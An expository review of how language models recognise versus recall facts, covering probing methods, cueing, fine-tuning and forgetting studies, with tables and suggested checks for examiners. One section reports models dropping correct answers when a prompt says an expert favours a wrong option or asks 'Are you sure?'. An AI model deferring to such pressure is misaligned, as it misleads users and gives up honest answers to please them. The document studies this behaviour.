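To judge a statement, a model needs both the relevant knowledge and the ability to understand a question about the statement. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, separated the two by comparing models' answers to judgment prompts with the probabilities the models assign to words. For example, they measured whether a model gave "arrow" more probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". They then asked the model which word was more likely to come next.

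Across six models and several tests of grammar and plausibility, measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as prompting them. The less a task resembled next-word prediction, the less the prompted results agreed with the direct ones. Models that scored above chance also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one alone. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a judgment prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

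For a fact, the direct test compares

P("Canberra" | "The capital of Australia is") with P("Sydney" | "The capital of Australia is")

If the model gives Canberra a much higher probability than the alternatives but labels the statement false, the problem arises when it makes or reports the judgment. However, the same sort of probabilities produce an open answer, so this test can't show that the model recognizes Canberra in any sense beyond being likely to generate it. The test also requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

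Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that extra task demands reduce smaller models' performance more than larger models'. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In a test of reasoning with number patterns, choosing an answer was easier than producing one, but the difference was smaller for larger models.

This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' result, in which a small model was much worse at picking answers. The results probably differ because the models chose answers in different ways. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, so the models didn't have to follow instructions or name an option. Jiang and colleagues asked the model for the number of the best answer. Small models may do worst in whichever format requires more of them, which is production in Hu and Frank's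 study and selection in Jiang and colleagues'.

### Option labels

When picking from labeled options, a model may identify Canberra as the answer but output the letter for Sydney, or no letter. Jiang and colleagues scored any reply without a valid option number as if the model had picked the worst candidate, which can only lower the score for picking. Such replies usually made up less than 5% of the total. Accuracy was similar when the researchers let models write out the answer after an invalid reply, so problems with labels probably explain little of their result.

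An examiner can test a single fact in a multiple-choice question by asking for the name of the answer instead of its letter. If the model reasons first, the error is visible when it names Canberra as Australia's capital but then gives the letter for Sydney. A preference for one position can cause the same failure, so the examiner should repeat the question with the correct answer in each position.

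### Distractors that attract the model

Models can score much lower on recognition when the wrong options are hard to rule out. On a summarization task in *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time with easy alternatives and 19% of the time with subtly wrong ones. People did well with both. Hu and Frank suggest that hard alternatives like these may explain why West and colleagues found generation to be stronger than recognition. Jiang and colleagues showed the opposite effect on TriviaQA. When they replaced wrong candidates with correct answers to other questions, the models did much better at picking answers than at generating them.

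If the same answer strengths determine a model's open-ended and multiple-choice answers, an answer that outranks every alternative on the open question should also outrank the three distractors in multiple choice. So if a model reliably answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital but picks Sydney from a list, something in the list or the instructions must be affecting its choice. Offering only Canberra and Sydney as choices, then only Canberra and an obscure town, shows whether Sydney in particular causes the error.

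### Pressure to change the answer

A question such as "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong, so a model may reject an answer that it would accept in a new conversation.

Models can abandon a correct answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 49.9% with filler text instead of a hint, 30.0% when the prompt said an expert favored a particular wrong option, and 84.9% when it said the expert favored the right one. On questions they had answered correctly in a separate neutral condition, Claude and Qwen followed the wrong expert 37% of the time, and Gemma did so 66% of the time. Some of these switches might have happened without the hint, and the study didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option with only the filler text.

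Repeated checks can have a similar effect. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reviewed their own responses in rounds until they accepted one. They left fewer correct responses unchanged in later rounds, and the process spoiled more answers than it fixed. Selection may explain part of this decline, since only responses the model keeps rejecting reach later rounds. Researchers can test for the effect of pressure by asking for the verdict once, in a new conversation and in neutral words, and comparing it with the verdict after the user expresses doubt.

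### A lucky first answer

When a model's answers are sampled, some apparent reversals involve facts that the model doesn't reliably recall. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" on half of its tries and "Canberra" on 35%. If the examiner asks once and gets "Canberra", the fact counts as recalled. If the model then picks Sydney in multiple choice, it seems to reject a fact it knows, even though Sydney was already its most frequent answer.

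Out of 1,000 facts like this one, about 350 would count as recalled after a single try. Only about 4 would count as recalled if the examiner asked about each fact eight times and required at least seven correct answers.

### Why most studies find stronger recognition

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. A question about a fact usually has one correct answer, which a model must find among many possibilities, whereas a creative task such as drawing a castle has many acceptable outputs. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 80% of the time at drawing a given object in the style of the game Minecraft, but only 40% of the time at finding the one correct name for what a Minecraft build represented.

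The gap also depends on which facts are tested. A model must recall a fact before it can go on to reject it, so well-known facts provide the most opportunities for a reversal. If a model recalls 98% of them and verifies 93%, the gap is −5 points. On obscure facts, the same model may recall 10% and verify 40%, a gap of +30 points. GPT-4 could answer 88% of the trivia questions, whereas Davidson and colleagues deliberately included lottery numbers that few texts mention.

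| | Makes recognition look stronger | Makes recall look stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One correct answer | Many acceptable answers |
| Facts | Partly learned or obscure | Well known |
| Model | Handles judgment prompts easily | Small, and has to follow instructions to choose |
| Distractors | Unrelated to the question | Close or misleading |
| Scoring | Raw accuracy, with credit for guesses | Chance-corrected accuracy, with invalid choices counted as wrong |

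### Checking an apparent reversal

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" but then fails the recognition question. These checks can help an examiner decide whether the fact or the format is responsible:

1. Ask the open question eight times in new conversations. If fewer than seven answers are correct, treat the fact as unreliably recalled.
2. Check that both questions mean the same thing. Gemma-2-2B's contradictory answers about olives, for example, may draw on botany in one case and cooking in the other, much as "Cooper" can mean a neighbor or a novelist.
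3. Repeat the recognition question in several neutral wordings without any hint of doubt. Include a false statement and a version in which the correct reply changes from "yes" to "no".
4. Offer a direct choice between Canberra and the distractor, in both orders, and ask for the name instead of a letter.
5. If token probabilities are available, compare the two names as completions of the same sentence.
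6. Run the same checks on other facts of the same type that the model reliably recalls.

If the failure disappears in the third or fourth check, the format caused it. If it remains but the model also rejects most other true statements about capitals, the cause is probably a general threshold for accepting statements or trouble with judgment prompts. The evidence that the reversal is specific to this fact is strongest when the model reliably answers "Canberra", accepts the capitals of other countries, and still rejects Canberra in every version of the question.

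## Finding where recall fails during an answer

Suppose a model recognizes Canberra as the capital of Australia in every test but answers "Sydney" to the open question. The wrong answer doesn't show whether "Canberra" was almost as probable as "Sydney" or had almost no chance. With some questions, a model may start correctly and go wrong later, answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". To find where recall failed, an examiner can sample many answers, score right and wrong candidates, or supply the start of the right answer.

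### Asking the same question many times

If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it never does so in *n* tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 31% will be missing from eight samples about 5% of the time. With 1,000 samples, an answer must have a probability of only 0.3% to be missing that often. So an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples is very improbable, but absence from eight samples is much weaker evidence of low probability. This calculation requires sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

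Large samples also contain more lucky guesses. A model that picked at random from 200 capital cities would have a 99% chance of naming the right one at least once in 1,000 tries. One success in a large sample is therefore poor evidence that the model has encoded the fact.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, works' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels, whose answers are harder to guess than capitals. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21% of the questions correctly on average. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 44% of the questions.

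### Scoring right and wrong candidates

A model may still have information about an answer that it never generates. To look for it, Gekhman and colleagues scored all the sampled answers to each question, adding the reference answer if the model had not produced it. Their measure of knowledge, *K*, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

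Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5. A stricter measure, *K\**, is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

*K* depends on which of three scores is used for the answers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. The second is P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to judge it. The third comes from a classifier applied to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the question and answer.

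The three scores can disagree sharply. These are Gemma's results for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
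| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The classifier orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it would label all six answers false. *K* measures how well a score ranks the answers to one question, so a perfect *K* doesn't imply correct true-or-false labels.

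P(True) gave a higher *K* than output probability for every combination of model and question type. This is a recognition-recall gap measured on the same candidates, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. The classifier did better than P(True) in every combination. Its average *K* was 40% higher than that of the best other score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

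For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had not generated it in 1,000 tries. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which counted only questions where the model never gave a correct answer in any wording and had less than a 1% probability of outputting the reference answer. Luck probably doesn't explain many of these cases, because a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first. Judging from the study's counts, the models gave an average of about 200 different answers to each question about a spouse.

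Competition between answers doesn't easily explain these cases either, because the strongest answer should appear at least occasionally in 1,000 samples. But the classifier, not the model, ranked the right answer first, so the result depends on what the classifier learned.

### What a trained classifier may add

Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave the classifier the model's correct answer and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes unusual outputs more likely. They removed overlaps with the test questions so the classifier could not have memorized the facts in the test.

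The classifier could, however, have learned to recognize how correct answers are worded. All the correct answers in its training data matched the wording of a reference database exactly, while the wrong ones were worded however the model produced them. The reference answers added at test time came from the same database, so the classifier may have ranked some of them first partly because of their wording, much as a model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice question by its style. One check would be to add a wrong name from the same database, such as another person's spouse, and count how often it ranks first.

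The comparison with P(True) is also uneven, because the classifier learned from 2,000 labeled examples while the model judged answers without any. Some of the 40% gap may come from that training. Including labeled examples in the P(True) prompt would make the comparison fairer.

Gekhman and colleagues discuss two other risks. A classifier trained on implausible wrong answers may learn to detect how probable an answer is. If its training data takes right answers mostly from questions the model can answer and wrong ones mostly from questions the model can't, the classifier may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer. The researchers designed the training to avoid both risks but did not test whether either would have affected their results.

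The results are good evidence that the activations contain information the models' answers don't reflect. They don't show that the never-sampled answers are encoded facts, because the models didn't produce those answers under any condition.

### Supplying the first token

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state can often find a word after hearing its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue. In their method, *First-Token Cueing*, they write the first token of the reference answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue with greedy decoding. For the capital of Australia, the reply might begin with "Can", and the model would have to add "berra".

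If an answer consists of one token, the cue is the whole answer. The main results therefore cover only answers of at least two tokens, which excludes about a tenth of the English questions. On three sets of trivia and search questions, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of the models' errors:

| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
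| Gemma-3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of those errors in every model except the three weakest. It also improved accuracy in all seven languages of a multilingual test, though the gains were small in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

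Sok and colleagues also supplied longer parts of the answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer cues corrected on top of that. In the largest model of each family, 15–19% of errors remained even when the model was given the whole answer. A model can extend a correct answer into a wrong one, as Llama-3.1 8B did when it turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River". The model that graded the answers also rejected some correct ones.

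### Whether the token gives the answer away

When a model corrects an error after being given the answer's first token, the new answer could be a good guess instead of a recovered memory. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess "Paris" when told that it starts with "P". First tokens reveal more than that, averaging three to four characters in the English questions, and the gains were larger with longer tokens.

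Several of the study's controls don't address this objection. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models, and a generic opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference. These results show that the token has to match the answer, which would also be expected if the model used it only as a hint.

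The overlap with reasoning is somewhat better evidence. Among the questions Llama-3.1 8B first got wrong but corrected with the cue, it solved 77% at least once in 16 attempts with reasoning and no cue, compared with 59% of all the questions it first got wrong. Sok and colleagues take one such success as a sign that the fact is encoded, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But the WikiProfile test of encoding uses the opening of a Wikipedia article, with reasoning turned off. One success in 16 attempts may also be a guess, and easier questions would tend to benefit from both reasoning and the cue.

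The cue is most likely to act as a hint when the model gave little probability to any correct first token. For each question, Sok and colleagues listed the most probable first tokens until their probabilities added up to 95%. In 57% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors, none of the listed tokens could begin the reference answer. The cue still corrected 40% of these errors, compared with 54% of the other errors.

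They then tested questions of this kind with a *crossed-cue control*. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two locations, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. If the answers are Paris and London, "P" is the correct start for one question and the wrong start for the other. This cancels out any advantage a token has regardless of the question, as when "Leon" almost always leads to "Leonardo". The main results include only questions for which the model gave the two starts probabilities within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

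Both cues usually changed the model's answer, so a change alone isn't evidence of recognition. The researchers instead compared how confidently the model continued each start, measured by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. If the token were only a hint, the model would be more confident after the correct start about half the time. The rates were 66.7% for Llama-3.1 8B, 65.0% for Llama-3.1 70B, 64.2% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 60.0% for Gemma-3 12B, each with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

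The models therefore have some information that favors the correct start, but the effect is modest. If a model recognized the correct start for some questions and chose between the two starts at random for the rest, these rates would imply recognition for about 20% to 33% of the questions. Llama-3.1 8B gave an exactly correct answer 30.1% of the time after the correct start and almost never after the wrong one, so choosing a start at random would give an exactly correct answer about 15% of the time. Choosing the more confident continuation raised this to 25.3%.

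Partial knowledge could produce the same preference. A model that knows only that a novelist was Japanese may continue the start of a Japanese name more confidently than the start of a British one, even though both names belong to the type "person". For Llama-3.1 8B, a clear preference remained with narrower types, such as cities or countries, but those types don't separate people by nationality either. Pairing questions about novelists from the same country and period would be a stricter test.

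An examiner could also test how often the model can guess the answer from the cue alone, much like a choices-only baseline for multiple choice. The prompt would give the answer type and the first token but leave out the question, for example "Name a city that starts with 'Can'". If the model often replies "Canberra", then completing the cue when asked for Australia's capital is weak evidence that it has encoded the fact.

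### Why the model can't find the start by itself

If a model continues the correct start more confidently, it might be able to try many starts and keep the best. Sok and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1 8B on 13,635 questions. For each letter and digit, they took the most probable first token beginning with that character and had the model complete the answer. This produced 36 candidates per question, and at least one was correct for 64.2% of the questions.

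Choosing the candidate with the highest total probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once, reached 53.0%. Choosing by confidence in the continuation alone lowered accuracy to 45.7%, because it replaced many correct answers.

The crossed-cue control compares the correct start with a wrong start of similar probability, but in an ordinary answer the correct start has to beat the one the model prefers. When Llama began its own answer with the wrong character, it continued the correct start more confidently than the median alternative in 82.7% of cases, but more confidently than the wrong start it had chosen in only 39.9%. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a model might continue "Can" more confidently than "Mel" but less confidently than "Syd".

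This pattern also fits the strength account, so an error that begins with the first token doesn't require a separate fault in retrieval.

### Errors that appear after the first token

Other studies also suggest that the first token matters most. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked predictions through a model's *layers*, the successive steps of computation behind each token. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a correct three-token answer became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Starting an answer seems to take more computation than finishing it. The analysis covers only four older models, and only their correct answers, so it doesn't show where errors begin.

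Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied false passages in models' replies. Uncertainty measures separated the first false token from true text with an AUROC of almost 0.8, compared with just above 0.5 for later false tokens. The prompts included source material, so this is weaker evidence about stored facts. Later tokens are also usually predictable from the ones before them, whether the answer is right or wrong.

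In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, an earlier paper by largely the same team as the cueing study, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found many errors after a correct first token. They added up the probabilities of every token that could begin a right answer. For St. Basil's Cathedral, one model split a total probability of about 0.5 between "Saint", "St" and "C". None was as likely as "Mos" at 0.31, so greedy decoding started the wrong answer. Such splits explain few errors in large models, though. Adding up the probabilities of alternative spellings before choosing a token corrected only about 2% of these first-token failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models.

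In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model assigned a total probability of at least 0.2 to correct first tokens, and the share was higher in larger models. Only about a fifth of these errors began with a wrong token. For Llama-3.1 70B, 610 of 1,659 errors (37%) began with a token that fit a right answer. A first-token cue can't help much with such errors, because the model already produces a suitable first token.

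This seems to conflict with the cueing study, in which on average only 7.4% of errors began with the reference answer's first token. The results differ partly because Yeom and colleagues counted the first token of any accepted name. A token can also begin many answers, so a high probability for "Adam" doesn't mean a high probability for "Adam Smith".

Grading may explain more of the difference. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained one of the listed names. A correct answer in another form could start with the right token but fail this check, so it would look like an error that arose later in the answer. They scored Llama-3.1 70B at 44.7% on questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, while the model judge in the cueing study scored it at 91% on TriviaQA and 54% on NQ-Open. The prompts also differed, but rejected correct answers probably explain some of the gap. They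 could also explain part of the increase with model size, because larger models give more correct answers that the check can reject.

Some errors clearly arise later, but 37% is probably too high for Llama-3.1 70B. An examiner can look for these errors by checking whether the wrong answer begins with the right token. If it does, supplying the second token as well may show where the answer goes wrong.

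### What each probe can identify

| Probe | What a success supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model can produce the answer without help, at roughly the measured rate | A rare success may be a guess |
| P(True) | The model can tell the answer from its own wrong answers | It may be unable to produce the answer |
| Classifier on activations | The activations contain information that favors the answer | The classifier may rely on wording or on its own training |
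| First-token cue | The model can finish the answer once it has the start | The token may have given the answer away |
| Crossed cues | Across many questions, the model has information that favors correct starts | The information may be partial, and the result for any one fact may be chance |

Repeated sampling is the natural first step because it works with any model that answers questions. If "Canberra" appears in 300 of 1,000 samples, the model can recall the fact but often gives another answer, and there is little need for the other probes, which are more useful when the answer appears rarely or never. The classifier needs access to the model's activations, and cueing needs control over the start of its reply, which companies may not allow. Telling the model in the question that the answer starts with "Can" could replace cueing, but the model then has to follow an instruction as well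 as recall the fact.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because the model may need a different cue, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. But if "Canberra" never appears in 1,000 samples and the model completes "Can" with something else, we have no evidence yet that it can produce the fact. Its correct choices in the recognition tests may then come from partial knowledge of Australian cities.

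## How training opens and closes the gap

Sampling and cueing test a finished model, so they can't show when it learned to recognize a fact or when it lost the ability to recall one. Researchers can find out by teaching a model new facts and testing it as it learns. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on a small set of examples after *pretraining*, its main training on a very large body of text.

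### Learning 150 invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They fine-tuned eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data contained no questions. After every *epoch*, or pass through the data, the models answered an open question about each fact and judged proposed answers.

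Verification improved before recall in every family and at both sizes. Partway through training, a model could be well above chance on verification and near zero on recall, so guessing doesn't explain the gap. Recall usually caught up with more training, and sooner in the larger models. The smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended.

Models may have succeeded at some of the early verification without knowing the fact. The false statements described in the paper's appendix pair an invented answer with a real question, such as the invented drug Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. A model can reject that because it knows how doctors treat malaria. It might then accept Hoibalbali as the cure for the invented disease Blue Striped Axzazari only because both names have become familiar. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease would test whether the model had linked the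 drug to Blue Striped Axzazari. Davidson and colleagues avoided such pairs because they have no well-defined answer, but the training sentences could state that each disease has only one cure.

### Why the training loss doesn't reveal the gap

Developers usually track a model's progress by its *training loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the training text. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. In these experiments, the loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

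Suppose a training sentence has 20 tokens, and recall depends on the first token of "Hoibalbali". If the probability of that token rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the sentence's average loss falls by 0.12, but the model will probably still give another answer. If the probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the loss falls by only 0.04, although this may be when the right answer becomes the most likely one. The other 19 tokens also affect the average, and the loss doesn't measure true/false verdicts because the training data contain none.

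### Training on unrelated facts

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia, starting at four points from 0 to 12 epochs after the models had learned the invented facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined more gradually and then leveled off, at a higher score in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original sentences. The raw scores exaggerate the difference between recall and verification, because guessing alone scores 50% on verification.

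The loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed, so it was informative about recall here. But it kept rising while verification held fairly steady, which made it a poor guide to what the models could still recognize.

### Replacing an answer

In the last phase, the researchers replaced the answer in all ten sentences about a fact and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge the two answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. If the same thing happened after a company changed its chief executive, a user who asked who runs the company would get the right name, but one who asked whether the former chief executive runs it would be told yes. This is a reverse gap under a scoring rule that requires a model to accept the true statement and reject the false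 one.

To look for the same effect in frontier models, they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs in the United States. Some false statements named another song from the top ten, and others named the song that had held that position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

The models rejected songs from nearby weeks less often than random songs, especially when the song came from the week just before or after. In a regression on 14,950 verdicts per model, the odds of rejection were lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random songs, by about 42% for GPT 5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash. With a 42% reduction in odds, a model that rejected 70% of random songs would reject about 58% of songs from nearby weeks.

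This is weaker evidence of a leftover answer than the experiment with invented facts. A song's position in a past week doesn't change, and the question names the week. A model that has learned only roughly when a song was at number three would make similar mistakes. It would also accept songs from later weeks, which can't be left over from before an update. Gemini 3 Flash's errors involved earlier and later weeks about equally often, which fits imprecise information about dates. GPT 5.4's errors involved earlier weeks more often, which fits leftover answers somewhat better.

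Models that learn about a change from ordinary text don't always switch to the new answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or head coach. They counted only changes for which the model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date and the newer name when it had one. Putting a date before the question restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of such cases, but the rate is high partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a date changed the model's preference.

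The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues' models saw only the new answer after the switch. Ordinary training text contains both names, and the older one may appear in more documents, so recall can also lag behind recognition after a change. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier evidence that models often pick the current answer in multiple choice but give an outdated one to open-ended questions.

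### Limits of adding facts after pretraining

Davidson and colleagues taught each fact after pretraining, in short sentences that stated it directly. They expect the gap to be at least as large with natural text, which is messier and repeats facts less often, but they didn't test this. Their results for stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers show a similar order in frontier models, though they didn't have access to those models' training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) provides more direct evidence about recall. Across several stages of pretraining for the open model OLMo, how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. A similar study that also measured recognition could test whether verification comes before recall in pretraining.

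The format of the training sentences may also have made recall harder. To preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, the researchers presented every sentence as a message from a user. The models therefore read the facts in users' messages but had to state them in their own replies.

How a fact is taught can greatly affect how well a model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching facts to Qwen3 models. After training on repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, because many answers were only approximately right. After training on varied examples of the same facts, the difference was 3 to 4 points. This shows that a model can learn a fact in a form it can't use flexibly, but it isn't a recognition-recall gap, because the difference came mainly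 from questions that required the models to apply or combine facts.

### What medical fine-tuning did to trivia answers

Fine-tuning can also affect how well a model recalls facts it learned in pretraining. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, then tested them on general trivia. On matched items from TriviaQA, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the facts were still stored but had become harder to access.

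The researchers' own error analysis explains most of the drop differently. They examined 300 questions that the original model answered correctly and the tuned model answered wrongly under exact match. In 77.3% of these, the problem was the format or length of the reply. For example, a tuned model might begin with the right answer and continue into an explanation. With four solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model got 90% of the 300 questions right.

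One would expect these errors from the training data, in which each reply gave the correct option and an explanation. The model's token probabilities are also consistent with this. The first token of the right answer was the most probable about as often after fine-tuning as before, so many of the new errors probably arose later in the reply.

If format and length explain 77% of the 19-point drop, wrong answers account for only about 4 points. There is still some evidence of recall failure among these wrong answers. After seeing the four examples, the model corrected 270 of the 300 errors. Only 232 of the 300 were problems of format or length, so it must have corrected at least 38 of the other 68. A few of these may have been valid answers that exact match rejected. The rest would be facts that the model stated only after seeing the examples, which suggests recall failure.

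Stable recognition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had just practiced answering multiple-choice questions. And recognition did not stay stable on every test. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 64.8% to 49.0%. *Knowing but Not Saying* therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Medical fine-tuning mostly changed how the model worded its answers, and it probably made a smaller number of facts harder to recall.

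Fine-tuning can also make replies too short. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models on short answers about technical and biomedical facts. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points, while the average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test they scored from the probabilities of the options, fell by only 0.4 points. The typical reply to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20. The tests cover different abilities, so the comparison doesn't measure a gap on the same facts, but it shows that a change in answer style can greatly lower scores on open questions while barely affecting multiple-choice scores.

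### Keeping the tuned model close to the original

Chen and colleagues' remedy, *Recall-Anchored Distillation*, adds a second task to the medical training. The model also reads 10,000 passages of general text in the style of Wikipedia, and training penalizes it when its next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. The total loss is

total loss = medical loss + 1.5 × average of min(D, 5)

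D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here *p* is the tuned model's probability for a token and *q* is the original model's. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *D* is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The cap of 5 prevents a few large differences from dominating. The researchers removed passages containing the test questions or answers, so the model couldn't relearn the answers from them.

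These are the exact-match scores on TriviaQA. "Same text, ordinary training" means that the model learned to predict the passages themselves instead of matching the original model's probabilities:

| Model | Original | Medical training | Same text, ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 44.0% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0% | 23.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
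| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |

The remedy recovered 36% of the lost accuracy for Llama, 27% for the smaller Qwen model and only 4% for the larger one. Scores on the medical questions stayed about the same as with medical training alone. Ordinary training on the same passages did worse in every case, so the benefit came from matching the original model's probabilities rather than from training on more text. But these scores can't show whether the remedy preserved access to facts or just the original style of answering.

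The choice of text may help explain why the recovery was only partial. The remedy keeps the model close to the original when it continues an encyclopedia passage, but the errors occur when it answers questions. Shi and colleagues compared the effects of applying a similar penalty to different kinds of text. Scores on an instruction-following test fell by 14 points when they used text that the original model had generated without a prompt, but by only about 3 when they used its replies to general instructions.

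### Why recall and recognition change differently

Davidson and colleagues propose that verification and recall have different exposure thresholds, so a model has to see a fact more often before it can state it than before it can confirm it. This describes the order in which the abilities appear but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that both depend on the same answer strength, and recall requires more of it. The strength account gives these scores if the true/false threshold is neutral and an open question has 1,000 candidate answers:

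| Separation (d′) | Verification, chance-corrected | Recall | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 2% | 36 |
| 2 | 68% | 12% | 56 |
| 3 | 87% | 41% | 46 |
| 4 | 95% | 76% | 19 |

If training steadily strengthens the right answer, the gap opens and then closes, and this happens in reverse if later training weakens the answer. A fall in strength from 4 to 2 lowers recall by 64 points but verification by only 27. Learning and forgetting can therefore both produce a gap even if recall and verification use the same memory.

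Recall depends on practice with the way a question is asked, as well as on the amount of exposure. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models the capitals of fictional countries through statements such as "The capital of X is Y". One model had previously seen other facts only as statements, and another had seen them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both could complete the statements about the new capitals almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the first model was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%, although neither had seen that form in training.

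The first model still scored 0% after four times as much training on the new facts. Yet when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful prompt, it answered correctly 96.3% of the time. The facts were stored, but more exposure alone didn't enable the model to retrieve them in the new form. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models recalled facts much better when training mixed statements with question answering than when the questions came afterward. Current chat models have practiced many kinds of questions, so such complete failures are probably rare. Jang and colleagues measured recall, however, and answering true/false questions may require separate practice.

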